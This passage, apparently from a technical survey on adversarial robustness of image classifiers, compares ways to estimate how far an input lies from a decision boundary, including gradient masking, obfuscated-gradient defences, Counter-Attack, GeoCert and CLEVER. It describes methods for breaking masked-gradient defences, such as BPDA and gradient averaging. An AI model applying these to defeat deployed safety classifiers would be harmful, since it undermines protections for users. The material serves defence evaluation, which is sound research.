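All four attacks can fail completely when the gradient carries no information. At x = −0.5 both neurons of the running example are off, and the margin is 2 at every nearby input. The gradient is therefore zero, so PGD and the Carlini-Wagner descent do not move from their starting points, and the linearisation in DeepFool and FAB has no boundary to step towards. A search over radii would keep doubling the radius without recording a success, and the input would look robust at any distance, although the real boundary is 1.75 away.

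This effect, called gradient masking, can also come simply from the scale of a network's scores. The gradient of the cross-entropy weights each rival class by its probability. If the scores are very large, the computer rounds the correct class's probability to 1 and the others to 0, and the gradient vanishes. Croce and Hein tested a defended CIFAR-10 network on which PGD left robust accuracy at 90.2% for changes of up to 8/255 in L∞. When they divided the network's scores by a million, which doesn't change its predictions, PGD reduced robust accuracy to 12.9%, or 2.5% with larger steps. FAB reduced it to 0.3% on the original network. FAB divides differences between scores by the gradients of those differences, so the scale cancels.

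Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, showed how common the problem was among published defences. They examined nine defences from one leading conference that claimed robustness without proof against attackers with full access to the network. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients, their term for masking that follows from a defence's design. Athalye and colleagues broke six of these completely and one partially, with a different method for each cause:

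- Some defences process the image with an operation that has no usable gradient, such as a denoising filter. The attack runs the filter as usual but computes gradients as if the filter had left the image unchanged.
- Some defences change the image or the network at random. The attack averages the gradient over many random draws.
- Some defences run a long loop of computations, through which gradients shrink to nothing or blow up. The attack rewrites the problem in new variables that bypass the loop.

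Adversarial training was one of the two defences that did not rely on obfuscated gradients, and it kept 47% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under attack.

Athalye and colleagues also list symptoms that testers can look for. An attack with an unlimited radius should succeed on every image, so one that doesn't is malfunctioning. Random sampling should not find adversarial examples in a ball where a gradient attack finds none. The running example has both symptoms at x = −0.5. A gradient attack from there fails at every radius, but one in 16 random inputs from the ball of radius 2 (−2.5 to 1.5) is misclassified.

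### Restarts, pools and attacks without gradients

Random restarts are the simplest remedy. In that ball of radius 2, three-eighths of the inputs lie to the right of 0, and PGD can reach the misclassified strip from any of them. The chance that ten random starts all land on the flat part is less than 1%. But restarts help very little if flat regions fill nearly all of a ball with hundreds of dimensions.

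An attack that needs no gradient can also get round masking, which is why AutoAttack includes Square. Square changes randomly placed squares of the image and keeps the changes that bring the network closer to an error. Such attacks provide less information per pass than gradient attacks, and they too can work poorly where the margin is flat. From x = −0.5, a change has to exceed 0.5 to affect the margin. Scionis and colleagues' pool contains only gradient attacks, and they acknowledge that it doesn't faithfully evaluate defences that obfuscate gradients.

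Using several attacks helps because they fail for different reasons. FAB did well where PGD failed on the badly scaled network, and Croce and Hein describe it as robust to gradient masking. But on a CIFAR-10 network with an obfuscating defence in AttackBench, two of three FAB implementations had an L2 optimality of about 1%, while one APGD implementation reached 95.8%. Those two FAB implementations found adversarial examples for more than 90% of the images, but the examples were much further away than necessary. One DeepFool implementation succeeded on every image with an optimality of 0.9%, so a high success rate is not evidence that the distances are close to the minimum.

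The optimality scores on this network also need some caution. One faulty implementation of APGD made a single forward pass, computed no gradient and succeeded on only about a third of the images, yet it scored 56%. Its failures should have lowered its score far more under the published formula. Comparing DeepFool with the APGD implementation that scored 95.8% avoids this problem because both succeeded on every image.

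Adding attacks to the pool does not always improve the estimate much. Marro and Lombardi attacked small networks with seven methods, including random noise and a one-step gradient attack. Removing these two barely changed how well the pool's distances tracked the exact ones. They concluded that the choice of attacks matters more than the number.

### Counter-Attack

Marro and Lombardi also use attacks as a defence, which they call Counter-Attack. The system attacks each input it receives. If the attack finds an input within a chosen radius ε that the network labels differently, the system flags the original input and either rejects it or passes it to a slower, more reliable classifier, such as a person. Otherwise, it accepts the network's answer.

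The system has only the input it receives, which someone may already have altered. Suppose the original input to the running example was 1.0, ε is 0.4, and an attacker has changed the input to 1.35, which the network misclassifies. Counter-Attack searches around 1.35 and finds correctly classified inputs just below 1.25, only about 0.1 away, so it flags the input. This works in general because distance is symmetric. If an attacker changes an input's label by moving it at most ε, the original is a differently labelled input within ε of the altered one.

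If the attack is exact, meaning that it always finds the nearest adversarial example, this argument guarantees that no change of size up to ε can produce a wrong answer that the system accepts. (The printed theorem has "greater than or equal to" ε, but the proof idea and the later discussion both require "at most".) The guarantee also holds for other norms, sometimes at a smaller radius. On MNIST, for instance, a guarantee for L2 changes of up to 2.8 also covers L∞ changes of up to 0.1.

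The guarantee has two drawbacks. An exact attack has to solve the same NP-hard problem as a complete verifier for every input that arrives. The system also flags unaltered inputs that lie near the boundary. With ε = 0.4, it flags the unaltered input 1.0, which the network classifies correctly, because the boundary is 0.25 away. This happens less often when the network is more robust.

An attacker who can make changes larger than ε can still defeat the defence by finding a misclassified input surrounded by a ball of radius ε with the same wrong label. On the running example, that means going past 1.65. Marro and Lombardi prove that, under a standard conjecture in complexity theory, finding such inputs is harder in the worst case than running the defence, because even checking a candidate requires proving that its ball is robust. They add that finding them is probably easy in practice when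 the attacker's radius is much larger than ε.

With a heuristic attack such as PGD, a flag still proves that the network is not robust at that input, because the attack has found an input within ε that has another label. However, the network may also fail to be robust at an input that is not flagged. At x = −0.5 with ε = 2, for example, PGD without restarts does not move, so the system accepts the input although the boundary is 1.75 away. Marro and Lombardi suggest combining the attack with an incomplete verifier, so that only the inputs on which both fail remain undecided.

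They also argue that an attack that never finds the nearest adversarial example can still be useful for estimating the radius if its error is predictable. If an attack always overestimated the distance by 10%, dividing by 1.1 would give the exact value. On their small networks, the average overestimate was between about 2% and 5%. But when the error varies between inputs, a corrected distance can fall below d*, so it is no longer an upper bound.

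## The gradient at one point as an estimate of the radius

The gradient at the reference input gives an estimate of d* without a search. The estimate is the margin divided by the slope, and computing it takes one forward pass and one backward pass for each rival class. A thorough attack takes hundreds or thousands of passes to find a nearby adversarial example.

### Deriving the estimate

Taylor's expansion approximates the margin near x by a linear function. For a small change δ,

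F(x + δ) ≈ F(x) + ∇F(x)·δ,

where ∇F(x) is the gradient, the list of slopes of F in each coordinate, and the dot means multiplying matching coordinates and adding the products. The right-hand side is zero when ∇F(x)·δ = −F(x). Many changes satisfy this equation, and the estimate is the size of the smallest one.

Hölder's inequality limits how much a change of a given size can achieve:

|∇F(x)·δ| ≤ ‖∇F(x)‖_q · ‖δ‖_p, where 1/p + 1/q = 1.

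Here p stands for the norm that measures the change, and q for its dual norm, which measures the gradient. L2 is its own dual, while L∞ and L1 are each other's duals. Since the left-hand side has to equal F(x), any change that brings the linearised margin to zero has a size of at least

F(x) / ‖∇F(x)‖_q.

Some change has exactly this size, because in the best direction the two sides of Hölder's inequality are equal.

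Suppose a network has two inputs and a margin of 7 with gradient (−3, −4). Raising the first input by 1 lowers the margin by 3, and raising the second by 1 lowers it by 4.

| Norm of the change | Dual norm of the gradient | Estimate | Smallest change |
|---|---|---|---|
| L∞ | L1: 3 + 4 = 7 | 1 | (1, 1) |
| L2 | L2: √(9 + 16) = 5 | 1.4 | (0.84, 1.12) |
| L1 | L∞: 4 | 1.75 | (0, 1.75) |

Each of these changes lowers the margin by exactly 7. In L∞, both coordinates can move by the full amount, so both slopes contribute to the drop. In L1, the changes to the coordinates add up, so the smallest change moves only the steepest coordinate. Dividing by the gradient's L∞ norm instead of the dual norm, L1, would give an L∞ distance of 1.75 instead of 1. On an MNIST image with the same slope in all 784 pixels, that mistake would make the estimate 784 times too large.

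With more than two classes, the gradient of F describes only the highest-scoring other class, and the decision boundary with a different class may be nearer. For example, if a class's score trails by 1 and the gap has a slope of 1, the estimated distance to its boundary is 1. If another class trails by 2 but the gap has a slope of 4, the estimated distance is only 0.5. *Provable Robustness of ReLU networks via Maximization of Linear Regions* (Croce, Andriushchenko and Hein, 2018) therefore computes the estimate for every other class and takes the smallest.

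### When the estimate is exact

For a linear classifier, the Taylor approximation is exact, so the estimate equals d*. Limits on pixel values can only increase the true distance, because they rule out some changes to the input.

*Evading Classifiers in Discrete Domains with Provable Optimality Guarantees* (Kulynych, Hayes and colleagues, 2018) uses such distances to find the smallest change that evades a classifier whose inputs change in discrete steps, such as a detector of automated Twitter accounts. The search tries the most promising changes first, and it is guaranteed to find the smallest only if its estimate of the remaining distance is never too large. The distance to a linear model's boundary meets this condition, as does any proven lower bound.

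For a ReLU network, the estimate is exact if the nearest boundary point lies strictly inside the same linear region as x. The boundary in that region is part of a flat surface, and the nearest point on that part is also the nearest on the whole surface. The running example, F(x) = 2 − ReLU(x) − 3·ReLU(x − 1), has a margin of 0.6 and a slope of −4 at x = 1.1, so the estimate is 0.15, which matches the distance to the boundary at x = 1.25. If the nearest boundary point lies on the edge of the region, the estimate can be too small, because the flat surface may come closer to x beyond the edge, where it is no longer the network's boundary.

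### Errors in both directions

In the running example, the estimate at x = 0.5 is 1.5, which is the length of DeepFool's first step and twice the true distance of 0.75. The second neuron is inactive there, so it doesn't contribute to the gradient.

The opposite error occurs in the network

H(x) = 2 − 4·ReLU(x) + 3·ReLU(x − 0.25).

At x = 0.1, the margin is 1.6 and its slope is −4, so the estimate is 0.4. But the second neuron turns on at x = 0.25, where the margin is still 1, and changes the slope to −1. The margin then reaches zero at x = 1.25, so the true distance is 1.15, nearly three times the estimate. Halving every estimate would correct the error in the running example but increase the error here.

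With many inputs, the gradient can also point in a poor direction. Gomes (2022), in *Measuring the False Sense of Security*, tested this on CIFAR-10 networks by comparing AutoAttack with the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which takes a single PGD step from the original image, as large as the L∞ ball allows. If the loss were linear throughout the ball, no other change would raise it more, so a stronger attack would gain little. These are the accuracies of three ResNet-18 or WideResNet-28 classifiers for changes of up to 8/255 in L∞:

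| Training | Unaltered images | FGSM | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 97.5% | 43.0% | 0% |
| Adversarial, using PGD at 8/255 | 66.0% | 35.0% | 27.5% |
| Adversarial, using FGSM at 16/255 | 71.0% | 77.0% | 0% |

For the network trained with PGD, one gradient step has most of the effect of the stronger attack. The network trained with FGSM classifies the attacked images better than the unaltered ones, yet AutoAttack succeeds against it every time. Gomes plotted the loss along the gradient for networks of this kind and found that it rises sharply near the image and then falls quickly. On such a network, both the size and the direction of the gradient are poor indicators of where the boundary is.

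### A certificate from one linear region

Local gradients do yield a certificate if the calculation includes the hidden neurons as well as the scores. Croce and colleagues prove this for ReLU networks in any Lp norm. The calculation has four steps:

1. For each hidden neuron, divide the absolute value of the number it receives by the dual norm of that number's gradient. This is the distance at which the neuron would switch if no other neuron switched first.
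2. Take the smallest of these distances. It is the distance from x to the edge of its linear region.
3. Compute the first-order estimate for each rival class and take the smallest. This is the distance to the linearised boundary.
4. Take the smaller of the distances from steps 2 and 3 as the certified radius.

No neuron switches before the edge of the region, so the network is exactly linear up to that distance, and any boundary within it coincides with the linearised boundary. If the linearised boundary is nearer than the edge, its distance is exactly d*.

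In the running example at x = 0.5, the neurons receive 0.5 and −0.5, both with a slope of 1, so the edge is 0.5 away on either side. The linearised boundary is 1.5 away, so the certified radius is 0.5, below the true radius of 0.75. At x = 1.2, the edge is 0.2 away and the linearised boundary is 0.05 away, so the certified radius is 0.05, which is exact. At x = 1.1, the first-order estimate of 0.15 is correct, but the certified radius is only 0.1 because a ball of radius 0.15 would extend past the edge at x = 1, where the gradients at 1.1 cannot rule out another boundary.

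These certificates are usually tiny because the neuron closest to switching limits the whole network. If a network had 1,024 neurons with switching distances drawn uniformly at random between 0 and 1, the smallest would be about 0.001 on average. Real switching distances don't follow this pattern, but Croce and colleagues found the regions of ordinarily trained networks too small for any meaningful guarantee.

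They therefore trained networks to have larger regions, by adding a penalty to the usual loss:

max(0, 1 − edge distance / γ_B) + max(0, 1 − boundary distance / γ_D).

The targets γ_B and γ_D were usually 1.5 to 2 times the radius for which the network was meant to be robust. The penalty is zero once both distances reach their targets. The boundary distance counts as negative for a misclassified image. In practice the penalty averages over many of the nearest switching surfaces so that training moves more than one at a time. The number included falls from 10% of the neurons at the start of training to 2% at the end.

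The table gives the share of test images for which the four steps produced the exact L2 distance:

| Dataset and network | Ordinary training | With the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, one hidden layer | 0.02% | 0.20% |
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing), one hidden layer | 0.37% | 11.22% |
| Fashion-MNIST, ten hidden layers | 0.04% | 9.90% |
| Traffic signs, one hidden layer | 1.12% | 99.7% |
| Traffic signs, ten hidden layers | 0.14% | 94.86% |
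| Traffic signs, convolutional | 0.00% | 0.00% |

(The 99.7% is 12,596 of 12,630 images, the count given in the paper's text, but the paper's table lists 99.97%.) The penalty worked very well for fully connected networks on traffic signs, but it produced almost no exact distances for convolutional networks on any dataset.

Even with the penalty, the certified radius could be far smaller than the true distance. On the MNIST network with one hidden layer, the single-region radius averaged 0.22, while an incomplete verifier by Wong and Kolter certified 0.69 on average. The true distance therefore averaged at least three times the single-region radius.

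Larger regions also help complete verifiers, because fewer neurons can switch between active and inactive within a given ball. Croce and colleagues ran Tjeng and colleagues' verifier on 1,000 MNIST images with a limit of two minutes each. On an ordinarily trained convolutional network, the verifier took almost 2,000 minutes and certified at most 1% of the images. On networks trained with the penalty, it took between 35 and 79 minutes and settled at least 99.3%.

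### Continuing into neighbouring regions

A certificate from a single linear region extends only to the region's nearest edge, but a search can continue past it by switching one neuron on or off and recomputing the linear function. Croce and colleagues checked up to five neighbouring regions, which raised the average certified radius on the MNIST network from 0.22 to 0.29.

Jordan, Lewis and Dimakis (2019), in *Provable Certificates for Adversarial Examples*, continue until the answer is exact. Their algorithm, GeoCert, keeps a list of the flat faces it has found, sorted by distance from x, and repeatedly removes the nearest one. If that face is part of the decision boundary, its distance is d* and the search ends. Otherwise, GeoCert enters the region on the other side and adds that region's faces to the list.

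On the running example at x = 0.5, the list starts with the edges at 0 and 1, both 0.5 away. The margin is constant beyond 0, and there are no more faces there. The decision boundary lies beyond 1, at 1.25, and joins the list at distance 0.75. It is the nearest face left, so GeoCert returns 0.75. On the network H at x = 0.1, the search passes edges at distances 0.1 and 0.15 and then reaches the boundary at 1.15. GeoCert thus corrects one estimate that was twice the true distance and another that was about a third of the true distance.

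This works because the linear regions of a ReLU network fit together along whole faces. Each face belongs to at most two regions, and crossing it switches exactly one neuron, unless the network's weights happen to align. Jordan and colleagues prove that the regions fit together this way and that the search order is correct. At every stage, the distance to the last face removed is a certified radius, so a search stopped early still gives a proof.

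GeoCert can be slow because the number of regions can grow exponentially and each region can have as many faces as the network has neurons. Finding the distance to a face requires solving a linear program in L∞ or a quadratic program in L2. An adversarial example at distance U shortens the search, because GeoCert can ignore any face further away than U and can often use a quick bound to show that a neuron never switches within that distance. Jordan and colleagues report larger certified radii than earlier methods under moderate time limits, but in the worst case GeoCert is as slow as other complete verifiers.

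### Bounding the error with curvature

A network with smooth activation functions has no kinks to mark where its linearisation stops being exact. A limit on its curvature can serve instead. Suppose that moving a distance s in L2 changes the gradient of F by at most M·s. If g is the L2 norm of the gradient at x, then

F(x + δ) ≥ F(x) − g‖δ‖ − ½M‖δ‖².

The right-hand side stays positive up to the radius

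r = (√(g² + 2M·F(x)) − g) / M,

so r is a certified radius. With a margin of 1.5, a slope of 1 and M = 1, the first-order estimate of 1.5 shrinks to a certified radius of 1. As M approaches zero, r approaches the first-order estimate. A ReLU network has no finite M across a kink, where the slope jumps, so a certificate there has to use the steepest slope anywhere in the ball.

Brau, Rossolini and colleagues (2023), in *On the Minimal Adversarial Perturbation for Deep Neural Networks*, also use curvature but start from a different estimate. They compute the gradient at x, follow it in a straight line until the label changes, and measure the path's L2 length t. Finding the boundary along the line takes about 17 passes per rival class, only one of them backward, whereas DeepFool recomputes the gradient after every step.

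The path ends at a real boundary point, so t is never smaller than d*, even if the slope changes along the way. On both one-input networks, t equals d* because only one direction leads to the boundary. With more inputs, t is larger than d* if the gradient at x points away from the nearest boundary point.

Brau and colleagues prove that, for inputs close enough to the boundary,

t/ρ ≤ d* ≤ t,

where ρ is a number between √2 and 2. Their proof limits two sources of error. Near the boundary, the gradient at x makes an angle of at most α with the best direction. The boundary itself stays within a distance of β·d* from a flat surface through the nearest boundary point. In the worst case, the path has to advance (1 + β)·d* towards that surface, and at an angle of α this takes a length of (1 + β)·d*/cos α. Setting β = cos 2α ensures that the crossing lies where the flatness limit applies, and reduces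 the length to 2·cos α·d*. Hence ρ = 2·cos α.

They choose an angle of about 43 degrees, which gives ρ ≈ 1.46, because that angle maximises their lower limit on the size of the neighbourhood where the inequality holds. If the path has length 1, d* then lies between 0.68 and 1.

The neighbourhood contains all inputs within some distance σ of the boundary. If σ is known, t certifies that a radius ε below σ is robust whenever t exceeds ρ·ε. This holds because either d* is below σ and the inequality applies, or d* is at least σ and therefore larger than ε.

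### How far the assumptions can be checked

The proof assumes that the margin has derivatives of every order, is positive everywhere outside some large ball, and has a gradient that is never zero on the boundary. Brau and colleagues concede that these assumptions do not hold in general. The second is harmless, since changing the function far from the data doesn't affect the distances of interest. For smoothness, they argue that a network can stand in for a smooth function that satisfies the assumptions.

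This argument doesn't help much with ReLU networks, because its lower limit on σ shrinks as curvature grows. The paper's limit is about 0.135 times the smallest gradient near the boundary, divided by the largest curvature there. Smoothing a kink creates high curvature. If the slope changes by 3 over a width of 0.001, as it might in a smoothed version of the running example, the curvature is about 3,000. With a smallest gradient of 1, the lower limit on σ is then only 0.000045. In the running example itself, a narrow enough neighbourhood of the boundary avoids the kink at x = 1. But in a network with many inputs, the surfaces where neurons switch usually cross the decision boundary, so no neighbourhood of the boundary avoids them all.

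No one can calculate the best σ for a trained network either, because that would require knowing every point where the gradient vanishes. Brau and colleagues instead estimate it from data. They take 60% of the test images, find those where t is more than ρ times the distance to the boundary, and use the smallest distance among them. A certificate needs a lower limit on the true σ, but this estimate is an upper limit, since a larger neighbourhood would include a known violation.

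The distances in this calculation are also estimates. For each image, the "ground truth" is the smallest distance found by DeepFool, DDN and a penalty attack in the style of Carlini and Wagner, so it may be larger than d*. The averages below cover images within 2.0 of the boundary for MNIST and traffic signs, and within 0.5 for the other datasets:

| Dataset | Smallest attack distance | Gradient path t | DeepFool | Estimated σ |
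|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1.172 | 1.467 | 1.526 | 0.59 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.255 | 0.385 | 0.318 | 0.08 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.283 | 0.483 | 0.346 | 0.13 |
| Traffic signs | 1.204 | 1.667 | 1.516 | 0.58 |

On CIFAR-10, the average path was 1.7 times the average attack distance, more than the 1.46 that the inequality allows near the boundary. Only 11% to 16% of the images in each comparison lay within the estimated σ, so the method applies mainly to images already close to being misclassified.

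To test the lower bound, Brau and colleagues ran four attacks limited to changes of size t/ρ. Within the estimated σ, the attacks found no adversarial examples on MNIST or traffic signs, but they found a few on Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10. The paper gives one image for each of these two datasets in its text, but three and five in a figure caption. The test is also not fully independent, because they had already used 60% of the images to set σ.

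The researchers compared t/ρ with CLEVER, the score based on randomly sampled gradients. They counted an estimate as too large if it exceeded the smallest distance found by any attack, including the penalty attack. Among the images within the estimated σ, t/ρ was too large on 0.12% to 0.54%, or one to four images per dataset, including two MNIST digits and four traffic signs. CLEVER's score was too large on 32% to 67% of the same images. However, each method was allowed only about 20 evaluations of the network per class, while CLEVER's recommended setting uses 512,000 gradients.

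## Sampled gradients as an estimate of the radius

The gradient at the reference input does not show whether slopes are steeper further out. Dividing the margin by the local Lipschitz constant L, the steepest slope anywhere in a ball around the input, accounts for steeper slopes within that ball. The CLEVER score uses an estimate of L from random samples.

### The Lipschitz bound

Suppose that F has local Lipschitz constant L in the ball of radius R around x. Then for every change δ of size at most R,

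F(x + δ) ≥ F(x) − L·‖δ‖.

The right-hand side is positive whenever ‖δ‖ is below F(x)/L, so no adversarial example lies closer to x than

min(F(x)/L, R).

The cap at R is necessary because slopes outside the ball may be steeper than L.

The proof follows the straight line from x to x + δ, which stays inside the ball. The margin's rate of change along the line is the dot product of the gradient and the line's direction. By Hölder's inequality, the size of this rate is at most the dual norm of the gradient, which never exceeds L inside the ball. The margin therefore falls by at most L per unit of distance. A ReLU network has no gradient where a neuron switches, but the slope along a straight line changes at only finitely many points. Weng and colleagues apply the argument between these points and add up the changes. With several rival classes, they compute the bound for each and take the smallest.

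In the running example, F(x) = 2 − ReLU(x) − 3·ReLU(x − 1) at x = 0.5, the ball of radius 1 runs from −0.5 to 1.5. The steepest slope in it is −4, so L = 4 and the bound is 1.5/4 = 0.375. This is half the true distance of 0.75, because the bound uses a slope of −4 over the whole distance, while the margin falls that fast only beyond x = 1. A smaller ball with R = 0.5 gives a better bound here. It ends at x = 1, so L = 1 and the bound is min(1.5, 0.5) = 0.5.

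### Why L is hard to compute

Jordan and Dimakis (2020) prove in *Exactly Computing the Local Lipschitz Constant of ReLU Networks* that no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee even a rough approximation of L, namely one within a factor that grows almost as fast as the number of inputs. The result holds when the change is measured in the L1 or L∞ norm. It assumes the exponential time hypothesis, which is stronger than P ≠ NP and implies that 3-SAT cannot be solved in less than exponential time.

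Jordan and Dimakis also give an exact algorithm, LipMIP. It extends Tjeng and colleagues' approach by encoding the backward pass, which computes the gradient, as well as the forward pass. This makes the problem larger than the one a complete verifier solves, so a verifier can usually handle the networks that LipMIP can, and it can find d* directly. For robust radii, LipMIP is mainly useful for checking faster estimates of L.

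### How CLEVER estimates L

CLEVER stands for Cross Lipschitz Extreme Value for nEtwork Robustness. For one rival class, and with the settings that Weng and colleagues used, it works like this:

1. Draw 1,024 inputs uniformly at random from the ball of radius R.
2. Compute the dual norm of the margin's gradient at each input and keep the largest value.
3. Repeat the first two steps 500 times to get 500 batch maxima.
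4. Fit a reverse Weibull distribution to the maxima and use its upper end point as L.
5. Return min(F(x)/L, R).

The largest sampled gradient can never exceed L and usually falls short of it. The fit is an attempt to make up the difference with extreme value theory, which describes the largest of many independent random numbers. According to the Fisher-Tippett-Gnedenko theorem, if the suitably rescaled distribution of this maximum converges as the sample grows, the limit belongs to one of three families: Gumbel, Fréchet or reverse Weibull. Only the reverse Weibull family has an upper end point. It gives the probability that the maximum is at most y as

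exp(−((a − y)/b)^c) for y below a, and 1 otherwise,

where a is the end point, b sets the spread and c the shape. Since no slope in the ball exceeds L, Weng and colleagues choose this family and take the fitted a as their estimate of L. For example, if gradient norms were spread evenly between 0 and 4, the largest of nine would average 3.6, and repeated maxima would crowd together just below 4. A fit can locate the limit from this pattern even if no sample reaches it.

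The theorem does not strictly apply to ReLU networks. Their gradient is constant within each linear region, so its norm takes only finitely many values, as Weng and colleagues prove for networks with one hidden layer. With enough samples, the maximum equals the highest of these values, so the maximum's distribution collapses to a single number instead of approaching one of the three families. In the running example, the only possible values are 0, 1 and 4, and nothing in a set of samples containing only 0s and 1s indicates that 4 is possible. Large networks have so many regions that their gradient norms may look continuous, in which case the fit could still be a reasonable approximation.

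Weng and colleagues checked the fit with a Kolmogorov-Smirnov test, which measures how far the data depart from a given distribution. In every setting, the fit passed for at least 93% of the images. This is weak support, because they tested the distribution on the same maxima they had fitted it to, which makes rejection less likely. A good fit to the observed maxima also doesn't guarantee that the end point is right.

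*Accuracy estimation of neural networks by extreme value theory* (2025) reports that standard methods for similar fits often produce a distribution with no upper end point, even for network errors that must have one. CLEVER avoids this by considering only distributions with an end point, so it returns one even when the data don't support it. *Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile* (2026), which cites CLEVER as a precedent, applies preregistered checks to such fits, including whether the result is stable when the threshold for an extreme value changes.

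### Steep regions that the samples miss

In the running example with R = 1, a quarter of the ball lies above x = 1. If every sample falls below 1, the largest observed slope, L, is at most 1. When L = 1, the estimate is min(1.5, 1) = 1, which exceeds the true distance of 0.75. The probability that all n samples miss the steep region is 0.75^n, or about 6% for ten samples and practically zero for 1,024.

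With more inputs, samples can miss the steep region almost every time. Suppose that the network has 784 inputs but only the first affects the margin. The boundary distance in L2 is still 0.75, and the slope is still −4 wherever the first input exceeds 1. But that region now takes up a much smaller share of the ball:

| Number of inputs | Share of the ball with slope −4 |
|---|---|
| 1 | 25% |
| 10 | 4% |
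| 100 | about 4 in 100 million |
| 784 | less than 1 in 10^50 |

With 784 inputs, all 512,000 samples would almost certainly have a slope of −1, and CLEVER would return 1. This network does not mask its gradients, so an attack that follows them would reach the boundary directly.

Random samples miss the region because they spread their change over all the inputs. In an L2 ball of radius 1 with 784 inputs, a random sample typically changes each input by about 1/28, since √784 = 28, while an attack can put the whole change into the one input that matters. Random samples also miss the region in L∞ if the margin depends on the average of all the pixels, because random increases and decreases nearly cancel out.

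A larger ball can help. With R = 5, about one sample in 400 would land in the steep region, and CLEVER would find the slope of −4. But a larger ball can also include steep regions too far away to matter, which makes the estimate smaller than necessary.

The bound also leaves some room for error, so CLEVER can underestimate L and still return a safe radius. In the running example, the radius exceeds d* only if the estimate of L is below 2, half its true value.

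### CLEVER's results against attacks

Weng and colleagues tested CLEVER on four MNIST networks, four CIFAR-10 networks and three ImageNet networks, with R = 5 throughout. These are some of the average L2 distances for a randomly chosen target class:

| Network | Carlini-Wagner attack | CLEVER |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, one hidden layer | 1.833 | 1.432 |
| MNIST, convolutional | 2.005 | 1.227 |
| MNIST, convolutional with bounded ReLU | 1.923 | 2.565 |
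| CIFAR-10, convolutional | 0.372 | 0.146 |
| ImageNet, Inception-v3 | 0.595 | 0.466 |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 0.647 | 0.299 |
| ImageNet, MobileNet | 0.603 | 0.439 |

CLEVER is supposed to estimate a lower bound on d*, so its scores should be below the attack distances. On the MNIST network with bounded ReLU, the average score is above the average attack distance, so at least some of the scores must be too large. A bounded ReLU is flat once it reaches a fixed maximum, which may make more of the sampled gradients vanish and would explain the high scores.

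The L2 score exceeded the Carlini-Wagner distance for at most 4% of ImageNet images on MobileNet and ResNet-50, but for 15% to 25% on Inception-v3, depending on the target class. The true error rates may be higher, because a score below the attack distance can still be above d*. In L∞, no ImageNet score exceeded an attack distance, but the average scores were only about a tenth to a third of the best attack's average distance.

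CLEVER did somewhat better at comparing networks. Defensive distillation, which retrains a network on the original network's output probabilities, raised both the untargeted L2 scores and the Carlini-Wagner distances. Bounded ReLU lowered both on CIFAR-10, but on MNIST it raised the average score from 0.72 to 0.83 while the Carlini-Wagner distance fell from 1.50 to 1.34.

A batch of 1,024 gradients took 2.9 seconds on MobileNet and 8.9 seconds on Inception-v3, so 500 batches would take about 24 and 74 minutes for each image and target class. Weng and colleagues found that 50 or 100 batches were usually enough.

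They also tried an older method by Wood and Zhang (1996), which applies extreme value theory to the slopes between pairs of random points. On the MNIST convolutional network it gave an average L2 radius of 9.6, nearly five times the attack distance. In a high-dimensional space, a line between two random points rarely runs close to the direction of the gradient, so the slope along it is much smaller than the gradient's norm.

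### CLEVER's results against the exact constant

An attack can show that a score is too large, but it cannot measure the error in L. Jordan and Dimakis measured that error with LipMIP on two kinds of small network. Networks of the first kind had 60 hidden neurons and distinguished handwritten ones from sevens, and L was measured in L∞ balls of radius 0.1. Those of the second kind had ten inputs and 70 hidden neurons and were trained on synthetic data, and L was measured over the unit cube.

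| Method | Type of result | Error in L, MNIST | Time, MNIST | Error in L, synthetic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest sampled gradient | lower bound | −42% | 0.33 s | −33% |
| CLEVER | estimate | −37% | 20.6 s | +28% |
| LipMIP | exact | 0% | 69.2 s | 0% |
| LipMIP relaxed to a linear program | upper bound | +39% | 0.23 s | +362% |
| FastLip | upper bound | +63% | 0.002 s | +388% |

An L that is 37% too low makes F(x)/L about 59% too large. On MNIST, CLEVER was only five percentage points closer to the exact value than the largest sampled gradient. The relaxed version of LipMIP was about as accurate as CLEVER and took a ninetieth of the time, and because it never underestimates L, its radius is a certificate. On the synthetic data, CLEVER was much more accurate than these upper bounds, and it overestimated L, which makes the radius too small rather than too large. But without the exact value,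 a user could not have known whether CLEVER's estimate was too high or too low on either network.

### Goodfellow's objection and the reply

The staircase in Goodfellow's counterexample is h(x) = ceil(c·x)/c, which rounds the input up to the next multiple of 1/c. With c = 255, this reduces the input to the precision of an ordinary image file, so the network stays about as vulnerable as before, but CLEVER returns its maximum, R.

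A staircase with jumps has no finite Lipschitz constant, so CLEVER arguably doesn't apply to it. Goodfellow therefore replaces each jump with a steep ramp, which makes the constant finite. If the ramps are narrow enough, the samples will still almost certainly miss them. The exact bound doesn't help either. Ramps that took up a thousandth of each step would be 1,000 times as steep as the function that the staircase approximates. Placed in front of the running example, they would raise L from 4 to 4,000 and cut the certified radius from 0.375 to 0.000375.

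He adds that rounding can have the same effect by accident. For instance, sigmoid neurons, whose output levels off at both ends, can saturate until the computer rounds their gradient to zero. CLEVER does not detect this, so a user with a high score cannot tell whether the network is robust or the gradients have disappeared.

Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *On Extensions of CLEVER*, reply that CLEVER is a tool for network designers, who know how their network processes its input. They handle the staircase with BPDA, a method from Athalye and colleagues that computes gradients as if the staircase had left the input unchanged. They also point out that CLEVER uses the network's raw scores, which avoids saturation in the final probabilities, and that random samples can escape a flat patch around the reference input. The running example at x = −0.5 supports this last point. The gradient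 there is zero, but the slope is −4 over an eighth of the ball of radius 2, so CLEVER would find L = 4 and return 2/4 = 0.5, safely below the true distance of 1.75.

Weng and colleagues tested BPDA on DenseNet-121, an ImageNet classifier, using 100 images and two transformations that mask gradients, JPEG compression and a reduction from eight bits per colour channel to three. The average scores fell by 19% to 28% instead of rising, and they conclude that the transformations add no real robustness.

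BPDA fixes the inflated scores, but it doesn't restore the bound, because the gradients it computes are not those of the whole network. For example, put a staircase that rounds up to the next multiple of 0.5 in front of the running example, and take x = 1 as the reference input, where the margin is 1. An input just above 1 rounds up to 1.5, where the margin is −1, so there are adversarial examples arbitrarily close to x. CLEVER with BPDA and R = 1 would find a slope of −4 at the rounded inputs and return 0.25.

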